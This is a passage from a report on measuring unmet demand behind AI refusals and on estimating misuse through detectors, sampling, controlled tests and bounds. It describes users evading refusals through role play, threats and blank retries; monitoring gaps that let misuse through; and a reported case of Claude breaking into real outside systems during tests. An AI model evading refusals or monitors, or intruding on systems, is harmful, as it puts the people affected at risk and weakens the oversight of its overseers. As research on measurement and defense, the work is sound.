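The adjustment was often large. Refused users of Koala-13b continued 21 points less often than answered users, but only 3 points less often after adjustment. For GPT-4o mini in the enriched pool, refused users continued 2 points more often before adjustment and 4.9 points less often after it. A provider that relied on the raw gap could therefore get the direction of the difference wrong.

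The ranges are wide partly because the same people appear many times. In the November 2023 pool, 93% of conversations came from an internet address with more than one conversation. Kireyev allowed for this in the table's ranges but not in the precision test, which required a range of at most 12 points. Four of the 13 pairs, including the one with the largest loss, would fail that test if it used the table's ranges. The loss from refusals seems to fall over time across the three versions of GPT-4, from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points, but the ranges overlap so much that the fall could be chance.

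Some of the smaller effects also depend on which judge labels the refusals. When Kireyev used only the second AI judge, the loss for Vicuna-13b shrank from 7.1 points to 1.8, with a range that included zero, while Llama-13b went from no effect to a small loss of 2.4 points. All three versions of GPT-4 still showed losses.

A hidden factor could still distort the results. For example, a writing style that the embedding misses might affect whether the model refuses, and people who write that way might also be more likely to give up. Kireyev calculated that in six of the 13 pairs, such a factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal between matched prompts to overturn the result. In the other seven, a weaker factor could overturn it.

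The strictest models are the hardest to measure. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, and for nearly half of them the estimated propensity for refusal was above 0.9. At a propensity of 0.9, each answered conversation has to represent nine refused ones. The estimated loss was 24.5 points, but Kireyev excluded it because the range was so wide, from 12.9 to 36.1. A separate filter with a fixed threshold would be at least as hard to study this way, because it leaves no overlap between refused and answered prompts.

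The datasets also limit how far the numbers apply to current services. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and the newest conversations are from July 2025. Both datasets come from free public chatbots whose users tend to be enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev used only conversations that opened in English. LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't record dates, user identifiers or the settings visitors could change to make the model's replies more or less random. WildChat records all three, although it identifies users only by a scrambled IP address.

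Even within WildChat, the result depends on who is asking. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal on general traffic and 2.9 on the enriched pool. A provider would therefore do better to run the method on its own logs than to use a number from the table. Labelling costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations.

### Votes and the decision to ask

Pasch measured reactions to refusals with votes instead of later messages. Chatbot Arena's users pick the better of two replies or declare a tie. In nearly 50,000 comparisons, ordinary answers won 36% of the time, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers.

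These votes have an advantage over a raw comparison of logs, because both models reply to the same prompt from the same person. They show that users strongly prefer an answer over an ethical refusal when they see both, but they don't measure how much anyone needed the answer, since a person who was only testing the filter would probably vote the same way. Ethical refusals did slightly better when the moderation tool had flagged the prompt, winning 11% of those contests and 7% of the others.

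The voters are also an unusual group. Voting is voluntary, and the site reveals the models' names only to people who vote, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) explains. People curious about models therefore have more reason to vote than people who came to finish a task.

Votes also don't capture people who expect a refusal and never ask. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) addresses this by using data from the same site to jointly model whether users write a risky prompt at all and which model's answer they prefer, given that either model might refuse. Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same refusal policy, proprietary models could gain market share.

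For a strict provider, this suggests that some of the demand missing from its log has gone to more permissive models. But the market shares come from a choice model fitted to votes, not from observing users switch services. Like the choice models for withheld tiers, this model depends on assumptions about what people do when they can't get their first choice.

### Ratings of how a model refuses

The wording of a refusal can change how users react without changing what they need. Zheng and colleagues showed prewritten replies to 480 people in the United States and collected 3,840 sets of ratings on measures such as satisfaction, frustration and willingness to use the model again. Each participant read a query with an assigned motive, harmless or malicious. The reply either answered in full, refused outright, refused with an explanation, suggested another topic, or gave general information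 without usable detail.

The last kind, which the researchers call partial compliance, was the least disliked form of refusal and reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with an outright refusal. Other studies also found that fuller refusals did better. Longer ethical refusals won more often in Pasch's votes. In Kireyev's November 2023 pool, short refusals reduced continued conversation by 16.6 points, compared with 9.6 for long ones.

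A provider that rewrites its refusal messages may therefore see fewer complaints and longer conversations even though it is declining the same requests. Partial compliance also complicates the sorting task, because by design it contains no phrase such as "I'm sorry, I cannot". A labeller that looks for such phrases will count it as an answer, so unmet demand will appear to fall.

The experiment also gives a reason not to treat anger as a sign of a legitimate need. The assigned motive had little effect on the ratings overall, but where it did matter, participants playing malicious users reacted more negatively to a refusal than those playing harmless ones. The researchers couldn't confirm that participants stayed in their roles, however, and none had a real task that the refusal blocked. The ratings therefore measure how people experience a refusal and can't be used to estimate the size of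 demand.

### What continuing and leaving can mean

A user who leaves after a refusal may not have an unmet need, since many people also leave after a good answer. In Kireyev's model, the user in one of the refused *Encanto* conversations would have had only a 29% chance of continuing even if GPT-4 Turbo had answered.

Some users who leave a conversation after a refusal try again in a new one. One of Kireyev's matched pairs consisted of two conversations from the same internet address, in the same month, with nearly the same prompt. The model refused one and answered the other, and the user abandoned the refused conversation and continued the answered one. If the answered conversation came second, the log contains an abandoned conversation but no unmet need. In the three largest WildChat pools, between 77% and 84% of the closely matched pairs came from the same address. Analysts therefore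 have to link retries to first attempts across conversations.

Continuing the conversation after a refusal is just as ambiguous. Kireyev used an AI judge to sort 3,046 user messages that followed a refusal and 2,000 that followed an answer. The table leaves out blank messages.

| The user's next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rewords or refines the request | 58% | 83% |
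| Tries to get round the model's rules, for example by role play or threats | 20% | 7% |
| Starts a new topic | 10% | 8% |
| Complains | 8% | 1% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 4% | 2% |

Attempts to get round the rules were three times as common after a refusal as after an answer, and complaints were eight times as common, so these are the clearer signs of a blocked request. Repeating or escalating the request is a weaker sign, because 78% of messages after a refusal were classed this way but so were 89% of messages after an answer, mostly ordinary follow-up questions. Users who repeated or escalated a refused request still wanted what the model had declined to give, so a long conversation can be a sign of unmet demand.

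The GPT-3.5 Turbo results show how persistence can distort the estimate. It was the only model whose users appeared to continue much more often after a refusal, by 8.2 points, although the range was very wide. Of all the follow-ups, 41% were blank, and 78% of those with text retried or escalated the request. A blank message makes the model reply again, and in a spot check the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to write. When Kireyev compared only different users with each other, the increase fell to 1.9 points and could have been chance. Someone who keeps retrying may have a legitimate task or may be probing for a way to misuse the model, and Kireyev's outcome measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

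Interviews can distinguish reasons for leaving that look identical in a log. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten professionals. One user was angry when ChatGPT recommended professional help but later decided that it had been right. Another came to accept the response as a safety measure but still felt that nobody could help. A third switched to Gemini, which was less thorough than the user wanted but gave some guidance.

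Of three users whose requests OpenAI's model refused, the first came to think the refusal was correct, the second still had an unmet need, and the third got some help from another company. If all three had closed the chat, their departures would look identical in OpenAI's log. Their prompts might not have distinguished them either. One user had been chatting about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the model treated this as a request for medical advice and told the user to see a doctor.

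Six volunteers can't show how common each of these outcomes is. A provider could learn more by asking a random sample of the users it refuses the same questions. The answers would depend on when it asked. Tang and colleagues had users and professionals rate the effects of example refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.49 for effects within the same day and 4.07 for effects over days or longer.

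## Estimating misuse attempts behind the same gates

The number of requests a provider's filter blocks can be far from the number of times people try to misuse its model, though it is the natural place to start an estimate. An invented month at an AI service shows how large the gap can be.

| What happened | Requests | People |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocked harmless requests by mistake | 700 | 500 |
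| The filter blocked attempts at misuse | 300 | 12 |
| Attempts at misuse passed as ordinary requests | 150 | 60 |
| The filter's reputation put would-be misusers off | none | 40 |
| Would-be misusers went to another service | none | 30 |

The log has 1,000 blocks from 512 people. If no person appears in more than one row, the service received 450 misuse attempts from 72 people, and another 70 people would have tried if the filter hadn't existed.

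Repeated attempts by the same person distort the count further. Suppose one of the 12 blocked misusers sent 200 of the 300 requests, which is plausible given how often refused users try again. If that person gives up, the number of blocked misuse requests falls by two thirds the next month, although 141 of the 142 people who wanted to misuse the model still want to.

### Correcting a count for false alarms and misses

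The formula that corrected the number of mistaken refusals also works for misuse. Statisticians call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges. The estimator subtracts the false-alarm rate, f, from the flagged share and divides the result by d − f, where d is the detection rate.

Because misuse is usually rare, the result is extremely sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are misuse, and the detector catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. It flags 800 cases of misuse and 9,990 harmless conversations, so 93% of its 10,790 flags are wrong. The formula recovers the right total only if the analyst knows f almost exactly.

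| False-alarm rate the analyst uses | Estimated cases of misuse |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | about 2,260 |
| 1.0% (correct) | 1,000 |
| 1.1% | about −270 |

Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 conversations that people have checked and found harmless. Checking the flags takes much less work. If reviewers check a random 1,000 of the 10,790 flags and find that 74 are real misuse attempts, the detector caught about 800 cases, and dividing by its 80% detection rate gives an estimate of about 1,000 cases in total. Counting only the chance error from sampling the flags, the 95% range is about 780 to 1,220.

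This shortcut still needs the detection rate, which is the harder of the two to measure because it depends on cases the detector missed. Analysts who measure the rate only on cases the detector found will get a figure that is too high. If the true rate is 40%, the same flags imply 2,000 cases.

A poor detector makes any correction unreliable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula becomes unstable when the detection rate d is close to the false-alarm rate f. If d is 5% and f is 1%, for example, the formula multiplies any error in the flagged share by 25.

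*Catching One in Five* (2026) found that, in a deployed system, an automated judge caught only about a fifth of the defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. At that rate, if the judge flagged one case in ten, the true share of defective cases would be between 29% and 56%. This range is only a rough illustration, because the study measured the detection rate over types of defect, while the formula needs the rate for each turn of a conversation. In the study's main batch the judge flagged nothing, so no correction was possible.

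The error rates also have to be the same in the data the analyst corrects as in the data used to measure them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It measured the model's errors on 164 pairs and applied the correction to 65,704. The smaller set contained no pairs in which humans had written both comments, and the study calls the assumption that the error rates carried over "plausible but untested". The assumption is less plausible for misuse, because people whose requests the filter blocks have a reason to send different ones, and a measured detection rate may be too high two months later.

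### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A provider can estimate the number of misuse attempts the same way with two detectors, without knowing either one's detection rate.

Suppose the first detector finds 300 cases of misuse, the second finds 200, and 60 cases are on both lists. The second detector found 60 of the first one's 300 cases, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all cases, its 200 are a fifth of the total:

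300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000

The two lists contain 440 different cases, so about 560 escaped both detectors. Chance alone puts the 95% range at roughly 800 to 1,200.

The calculation assumes that a case on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice both detectors tend to find the same easy cases, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are really 5,000 attempts. The detectors independently find 30% and 20% of the 1,000 clumsy ones, and both miss all 4,000 careful ones. The lists would be the same, and the estimate would still be 1,000.

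Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the second detector concentrates on subjects that the first does not cover, the overlap might shrink to 10 cases and the estimate would rise to 6,000. The estimate also rises if each detector finds a different account belonging to the same person and nobody links the two. False alarms raise it too. If 100 cases on the first list and 50 on the second are harmless, and none of these is on both lists, the correct estimate is 200 × 150 / 60 = 500. Someone therefore has to confirm the cases on each list before multiplying.

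Detectors that rely on different evidence are less likely to share blind spots. A classifier that reads prompts and a list of accounts reported by outside victims would make a better pair than two classifiers trained on the same examples. But careful misusers may evade both detectors, so even with clean lists it is safer to treat 1,000 as the number of cases of the kind these detectors can find.

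### What an empty search rules out

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 conversations chosen at random from ten million and find no misuse. If the true share of misuse is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the 95% upper confidence limit is about 10,000 cases among the ten million. The upper limit on p is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations reviewed. To lower the limit to 100 cases in ten million, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 conversations and find no misuse.

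The limit assumes that reviewers recognise every case they read. If they recognise only half, it doubles to 20,000. Some misuse is almost impossible to recognise from one conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps advertised as fully human. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages for these profiles in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model looked like ordinary role play, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money. A reviewer reading random exchanges would probably have passed nearly all of them. Sampling whole accounts would work better here, although the studio also spread its activity over many accounts.

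The limit also applies only to the records the sample was drawn from. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example involving the conduct of models instead of users. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases where Claude had broken into real outside systems, and found three. A fourth case was in a set of transcripts that the search should have included but missed.

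Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents again, but no others as serious. This is some evidence that the wider scan worked, but a scan that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. The four were also similar, as all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them again is weak evidence that the scan would detect a different kind of incident.

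### Deterrence and displacement

When attempts fall after a provider tightens a filter, some people may have given up, which criminologists call deterrence, and others may have gone elsewhere, which they call displacement. The provider's own log looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a measure of total harm that doesn't depend on one provider's records.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) uses several such measures to study websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic to knock it offline. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 of these services, about half of those then operating. The researchers tracked visits to the sites and compared them with attack records from two academic sensor networks, a network security company and the services'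 own published totals.

| Measure | Result after the first seizures |
|---|---|
| Services that came back | 25 of 48, after a median of 19 hours |
| Traffic to the sites that came back | 80–90% lower than before the seizures |
| Attacks worldwide | 20–40% lower |
| Time until attacks recovered | about six weeks at most |

Attacks worldwide fell much less than visits to the seized sites that came back online, and soon recovered, so an operator looking only at visits to its own site might have concluded that most demand had disappeared. The difference between the two declines doesn't measure displacement, because two large services that accounted for over half of self-reported attacks survived the seizures. Attacks would not have fallen by 80–90% even if every customer of the seized sites had quit.

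The recovery is better evidence of displacement. Traffic to the seized services and their replacements stayed low while attacks returned to their old level, so the later attacks must have come largely from elsewhere. The two large services that survived kept growing at about their previous rate, and the researchers attribute the recovery to small new services. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site visited at least one other, so many customers already knew where else to look.

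The study also found signs of deterrence. Twenty-three services never returned, and people on a hacking forum became more worried about arrest. An earlier campaign is a cleaner test of deterrence because it didn't close any services. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. Some would-be attackers apparently decided not to attack, although they still could have. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

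Even the fall of 20–40% may overstate what the seizures achieved, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. In May 2023 police seized 11 services, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, and the researchers found no clear effect on the number of attacks.

AI providers rarely have an outside measure this good. Sensors can record a flood of traffic no matter who sold the attack, but a fraudulent email doesn't show which model, if any, wrote it. A provider that sees attempts fall by 80% after tightening its filter therefore can't claim to have prevented 80% of the harm. Some of the missing attempts may also be in the provider's log, where they look like ordinary requests.

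### What providers' misuse reports count

Police statistics have a similar gap. Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for crimes that never reach official records, and Vu and colleagues describe cheap, high-volume online crime as largely underreported. Recorded crime can also rise when police look harder, even if offending stays the same. Victim surveys help measure burglary because people know when someone has burgled their home. They would help less with AI misuse, because the victim of a scam may not know that a model was involved and a blocked attempt has no victim to survey.

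*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only banned accounts whose activity was known in enough detail to classify their methods, so it also leaves out any misuse that Anthropic missed. Four fifths of the accounts used Claude Code, perhaps because most attackers prefer it or because its long working sessions leave investigators more evidence.

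The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The number of higher-risk accounts for every low-risk one therefore rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. If the real mix of attackers hadn't changed, Anthropic would have had to become roughly 2.5 times as good at catching and documenting higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That's a large improvement for one year, but it's possible, particularly if investigators had started to concentrate on serious cases. The study also found more accounts asking for help inside networks they had already broken into, which is some evidence of a real change. Neither finding gives the total number of attackers.

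Anthropic's September 2026 report collects case studies that the company says "aren't typical misuse", but they show how much estimates of misuse depend on the unit counted. Between May and July 2026, one campaign that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba sent Claude over 151 million exchanges to collect training material for its own models. That campaign could be counted as one actor, thousands of accounts or 151 million exchanges. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Judged by bans, that week would have looked like a great success, though the number of exchanges might hardly have changed.

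Another case mixes misuse with ordinary demand. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Classifying those requests by account would count all of them as misuse, even though most would probably be classed as legitimate based on their content.

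The recorded reason for a ban can be misleading too. Two of the report's cases involved researchers in state-backed programmes who were redesigning toxins, work that could lead to medicines or to weapons. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through, because the company had designed it to keep information about known weapons from novices. Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from regions where it doesn't offer the service, so a table of bans by reason would list them as location violations. Correcting for missed cases can't settle whether these two count as biological misuse, because that depends on the definition and on intentions that the prompts don't reveal.

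### Inferring low risk from few alarms

Providers also use monitoring to argue that a risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that there was a low risk of its models causing serious harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

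The review is about the conduct of models, but the same doubt applies to misuse by people. Few alarms are good evidence of little misuse only if a lot of misuse would have set off more. Suppose a provider initially considers low and high misuse equally likely, and low misuse would produce a month with few alarms 95% of the time. If high misuse would produce such a month only 10% of the time, seeing one raises the probability of low misuse from 50% to about 90% (0.95 / 1.05). If the monitoring is so weak that high misuse would produce one 90% of the time, the probability rises only to about 51% (0.95 / 1.85).

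Monitoring can also weaken without anyone noticing. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological threats. The detection rate is zero for any traffic that a classifier doesn't check, so a month without alarms is equally likely whether misuse is low or high.

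## Bounds and deliberate tests when the log cannot settle the answer

An estimate of demand above a provider's highest limit always depends on an assumption, even with a larger log. The provider can work out how much it could lose if the assumption is wrong, or it can change a refusal rule, rate limit or access tier for a few users or requests and see what happens. The theory behind both approaches comes mostly from inventory research, but researchers have tried some of the tests on language models.

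### Different demand, identical logs

Suppose a service limits every user to 10 requests a day, and every user in the log stops at 10. The provider is sure that nobody wants more than 50. It has to decide how much capacity to reserve for each user, and it loses 1 cent for each request's worth of capacity that sits idle and 1 cent for each request it lacks the capacity to serve.

Everyone may want exactly 10 requests, or everyone may want 50. The log would show a column of 10s in both cases, however many rows it has. The provider loses 40 cents per user per day if it reserves 10 requests and people want 50, or if it reserves 50 and they want 10. Reserving 30 loses 20 cents in either case, which is the smallest possible worst-case loss.

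In September 2026 Qin and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let λ be the limit in every record, D̄ the highest possible demand, h the cost of one unit of idle capacity and p the cost of one missing unit. Whatever method the planner uses, and however many records it has, some pattern of demand makes its expected loss at least:

min(h, p) / 2 × (D̄ − λ)

The loss here is the extra cost compared with the best choice for that pattern of demand. The proof needs only two patterns, one in which demand is always λ and one in which it is always D̄. A planner who knew which was true would match it and incur no cost, but the log is the same under both, so the planner can't tell. A reserve of y between λ and D̄ costs h(y − λ) under the first pattern and p(D̄ − y) under the second. The gaps y − λ and D̄ − y add up to D̄ − λ, so the two costs add up to at least min(h, p) × (D̄ − λ), and at least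 one of them is half of that or more.

In the example, the formula gives 1/2 × 40 = 20 cents. Ten times as many records under the limit of 10 would not change this figure, but records under a limit of 30 would halve it to 10 cents.

This describes the worst case. If most users in the log stop well below the limit, then not everyone wants 50, and the log may already be enough to make the decision, as it is when the cheapest reserve is the median. The formula also requires a value for D̄. A provider can guess how much one person could type in a day, but a script can send millions of requests, so there may be no useful upper limit for API customers.

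### Data debt

If a provider chose whom to limit using information it didn't record, its log may not be enough to make a decision, even if the log includes people with no limit. Chen and colleagues studied this problem in November 2026 for shops where a manager stocks more whenever an unrecorded forecast predicts a busy day. An AI company would have the same problem if its sales team gave a new feature to the accounts they expected to use it, without recording why.

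Suppose 40% of accounts have the feature, and half of those use it. In the log, 20% of all accounts have a demand of one, 20% have a demand of zero, and the demand of the other 60% is hidden. If the hidden accounts could have any demand, the true share of accounts with zero demand lies between 20% and 80%.

Chen and colleagues narrow this range with a number called Γ (gamma), which limits how different the hidden group can be from the visible one. At each level of demand d, they compare the odds of stopping at d with the odds of going further:

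1/Γ ≤ (odds of stopping at d in the hidden group) / (odds of stopping at d in the visible group) ≤ Γ

Among the visible accounts, the odds of zero demand are 1:1. With Γ = 11, the odds in the hidden group can range from 1:11 to 11:1, so between 1/12 and 11/12 of the hidden accounts have zero demand. That is 5% to 55% of all accounts. Adding the visible accounts with zero demand, which make up 20% of all accounts, gives a true share between 25% and 75%.

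The provider must decide whether to reserve capacity for each account. In the paper's example, reserving costs 0.30, plus 0.20 if the capacity goes unused, and a shortage costs 0.80. If 25% of accounts want nothing, reserving costs 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.35 on average and not reserving costs 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so the provider should reserve. If 75% want nothing, reserving costs 0.45 and not reserving costs 0.20, so it shouldn't. The wrong choice costs an extra 0.25 in either case.

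This extra cost is called *regret*. A cautious provider works out the largest regret each option could have and picks the option with the smallest. Chen and colleagues call the regret that remains after this choice the *data debt* of the log. Here it is 0.25, which is the largest regret for both options. More records of the same kind would make the estimates of 20%, 20% and 60% more precise but would not reduce the debt.

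The options are not equally bad if a shortage costs 1.20 instead of 0.80.

| Choice | Regret if 25% want nothing | Regret if 75% want nothing | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve capacity | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Don't reserve | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |

The provider should now reserve capacity. At these costs, reserving is the best choice for every possible share of zeros if Γ is below about 2.8. A provider confident that Γ is no more than 2 therefore has no data debt, even though it knows only that between 40% and 60% of accounts want nothing.

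With rate limits, the visible group at a given level is the user-days whose limit was higher than that level. Setting Γ = 1 makes the two groups' odds equal and gives the product-limit estimator, so Γ measures how far the truth may be from that estimator's assumption. Γ doesn't help above the highest limit because there is no visible group to compare with.

Γ can't be estimated from the log, and guessing it too low can produce a range of possible demand that misses the truth. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, the true Γ was 3 but the analyst used 1.5. The analyst's range included the true demand 98.5% of the time with 100 records but only 25.4% of the time with 1,000, because the extra data narrowed the range around the wrong answer.

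Bounds that settle each month's decision separately can also fail to settle a decision that covers several months. Suppose a block of computing time costs 0.70, a shortage costs 1, and the chance of needing the block is somewhere between 35% and 65% in each of two independent months. Buying the block for one month alone is never worthwhile, because it saves at most 0.65 on average. But if the block stays valid until someone uses it, its average saving equals the chance of needing it at least once, which is between 58% (1 − 0.65²) and 88% (1 − 0.35²). That range includes the price of 0.70, so the provider again can't tell whether to buy.

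### What a few unrestricted observations add

Removing the limit for a few observations can reduce the worst case far more than collecting many more observations with the limit in place. Kumar and Mouchtaki calculated the exact gain for a shop. To apply their example to an AI service, suppose daily demand never exceeds 100 requests and the usual limit is 80. Being one request short of capacity costs the provider 80 cents, and having capacity for one request too many costs 20 cents, so the best reserve is enough capacity to cover demand on 80% of days. The provider has 50 records in total.

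| Unrestricted records among the 50 | Worst-case regret per day, product-limit rule | Worst-case regret per day, Kumar and Mouchtaki's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.30 | $3.20 |
| 1 | $3.30 | $1.80 |
| 2 | $2.60 | $1.10 |
| 5 | $1.70 | $1.00 |

One unrestricted record cuts the product-limit rule's worst-case regret by about 23.5%, and five cut it by about 61%. For example, when more than a fifth of the records stop at 80 and none is higher, the records don't show where the 80% level lies, so the rule reserves the full 100. Adding a single unrestricted record of 87 requests gives the rule a better figure than 100.

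Kumar and Mouchtaki's rule sorts the recorded values and picks one at random, with probabilities chosen to minimize the worst-case regret. When five of 50 records are unrestricted, that regret is only about 5% above the lowest that any rule could guarantee if all 50 were unrestricted. When every record is limited, adding more soon stops helping, and the product-limit rule's worst-case regret levels off after a few tens of records.

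A provider that treats recorded use as demand benefits much less from the same test. When the limit was 70, adding limited records to a few unrestricted ones often made this method's estimates worse, because the limited records outnumbered the informative ones.

These percentages probably won't carry over to an AI service. They are for the worst possible pattern of demand, and they assume that the maximum demand is known and that records are independent, but five days of records from one heavy user are not independent. Precision still depends on the number of high-limit records. Qin and colleagues proved that the total number of records needed to learn a good restocking rule grows in proportion to 1/r, where r is the share of records with a high enough limit. If only one record in 20 qualifies, the provider needs about 20 times as many records as it would if they all did.

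A test may also provide certainty without saving any money. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, 1,600 extra observations with nothing hidden were enough to prove, in all 500 runs of each scenario, that one rule was best. But the rule chosen before the test was already the best, so the test did not change the choice.

### Tests a provider can run

| Test | What it can measure | What it misses |
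|---|---|---|
| Give random users different limits | Demand up to the highest limit tested | People who left or never signed up |
| Lift a limit for everyone for a while | Total load, including slower replies | What would have happened anyway in those weeks |
| Run a new filter silently beside the old one | Which decisions would change | How users would respond to the change |
| Have people review a random sample of blocked prompts | The legitimate share of blocks | What users would have done with an answer |
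| Replay old prompts through a model offline | What the model would have answered | What users would have done next |

The first two tests change what users get. The other three can run without users noticing, so they are cheaper and less risky, but they don't show how users respond to different refusal rules, rate limits or access tiers.

### Changing the limits

A test with random limits should raise them rather than lower them, because higher limits don't harm the users in the test and the unknown demand is above the current limit. Suppose the provider raises the limit from 20 requests a day to 40 for 1,000 random users, and 12% go past 20 on a typical day. The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 10% to 14%. Removing the limit would make average demand harder to measure, because one script sending 5,000 requests would add 5 requests per user to the average. The limit of 40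 prevents this but leaves demand above 40 unknown.

Chen and colleagues recommend recording, before the random draw, the limit each customer would otherwise have had. In the earlier example, the sales team would first list the accounts it planned to include, and the provider would then give the feature to a random sample of both listed and unlisted accounts. If the odds of wanting nothing are 1:1 among the listed accounts and 2:1 among the others, Γ must be at least 2. The provider can then replace its guess with a measurement, though it should allow for chance error.

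The limits shouldn't respond to demand during the test. If the provider raises a user's limit the day after the user reaches it, the limits carry information about demand, and Qin and colleagues' guarantees no longer apply. Giving everyone in a workspace the same limit is also safer, because otherwise a user who runs out can ask a colleague with a higher limit to run a prompt.

An Anthropic test in April 2026 shows how easily the comparison can go wrong. The company removed Claude Code, its coding tool, from the $20-a-month Pro plan for what its head of growth called "~2% of new prosumer signups", as The Decoder reported. But it also changed the public pricing table and a support page. Willison, a programmer, doubted the 2% figure because everyone he had talked to was seeing the new table.

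If people outside the test group also believed that Pro had lost Claude Code, the two groups differed less than planned. Suppose the news made 10 of every 100 interested people in each group give up. The comparison would then show no effect, even though the company had lost a tenth of its potential customers. A test that counted only new subscribers would also miss anyone who read the table and left before signing up.

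Lifting a limit for everyone avoids this kind of leak but leaves no untreated group. OpenAI's suspension of the five-hour Codex limit in the summer of 2026 could serve as such a test, although the weekly limit still applied and summer holidays may have changed how much people worked. Analysts can partly correct for such changes by comparing the affected users with others whose limits stayed the same. Suppose Plus users go from 9 requests a day to 12 after a limit disappears, while business customers with unchanged limits go from 20 to 22 over the same weeks, a rise of 10%. Plus use would probably have risen to 9.9 anyway, so the limit was holding back about 2.1 requests a day rather than the full increase of 3.

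This assumes both groups would have grown at the same rate, which the provider can check against earlier months. Users who know the limit will return may also do next month's work early. If their use drops below normal afterwards, the provider should subtract the shortfall from its estimate.

### Silent filters and offline replay

A provider can test a new filter by running it on live requests while the old one still controls what users see. Suppose the old filter blocks 10,000 of a million requests. The new one would block 5,000 of those, plus 1,000 that the old filter allows. For those 1,000, the provider already has the answers and the users' next messages, so it can check whether blocking them would be right. For the 5,000 that the old filter blocks and the new one would allow, it has only the prompts.

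The same arrangement works for comparing models. LiteLLM's *Shadow Evaluations*, the documentation for a tool that routes requests between models, describes copying a share of live requests to a second model without sending its answers to users. An AI judge then compares the two answers without knowing which model wrote each. On the company's own traffic, the judge rated the router's choice as equal to or better than the current model 88.1% of the time. The test didn't measure users' opinions.

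In a closed test, the provider can also find out what would happen with no filter. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) compares several placements of a production text filter against a no-filter reference, using prompts and responses that people had labelled for harm. It measures both the share of turns blocked and the harmful responses shown. Both measures are necessary because a filter that blocked everything would let no harmful responses through.

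The provider should fix the acceptable trade-off before seeing the results. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes such a rule for reducing false alarms. An experiment could advance only if any fall in recall, the share of real problems that the system catches, stayed within a preset range. Without such a rule, a team that wants fewer complaints could accept a filter that just catches fewer real problems.

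Offline replay goes further by generating new answers to old prompts. The largest published test is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used an AI grader to count misbehaviour. After the model's release, they applied the same grader to real traffic.

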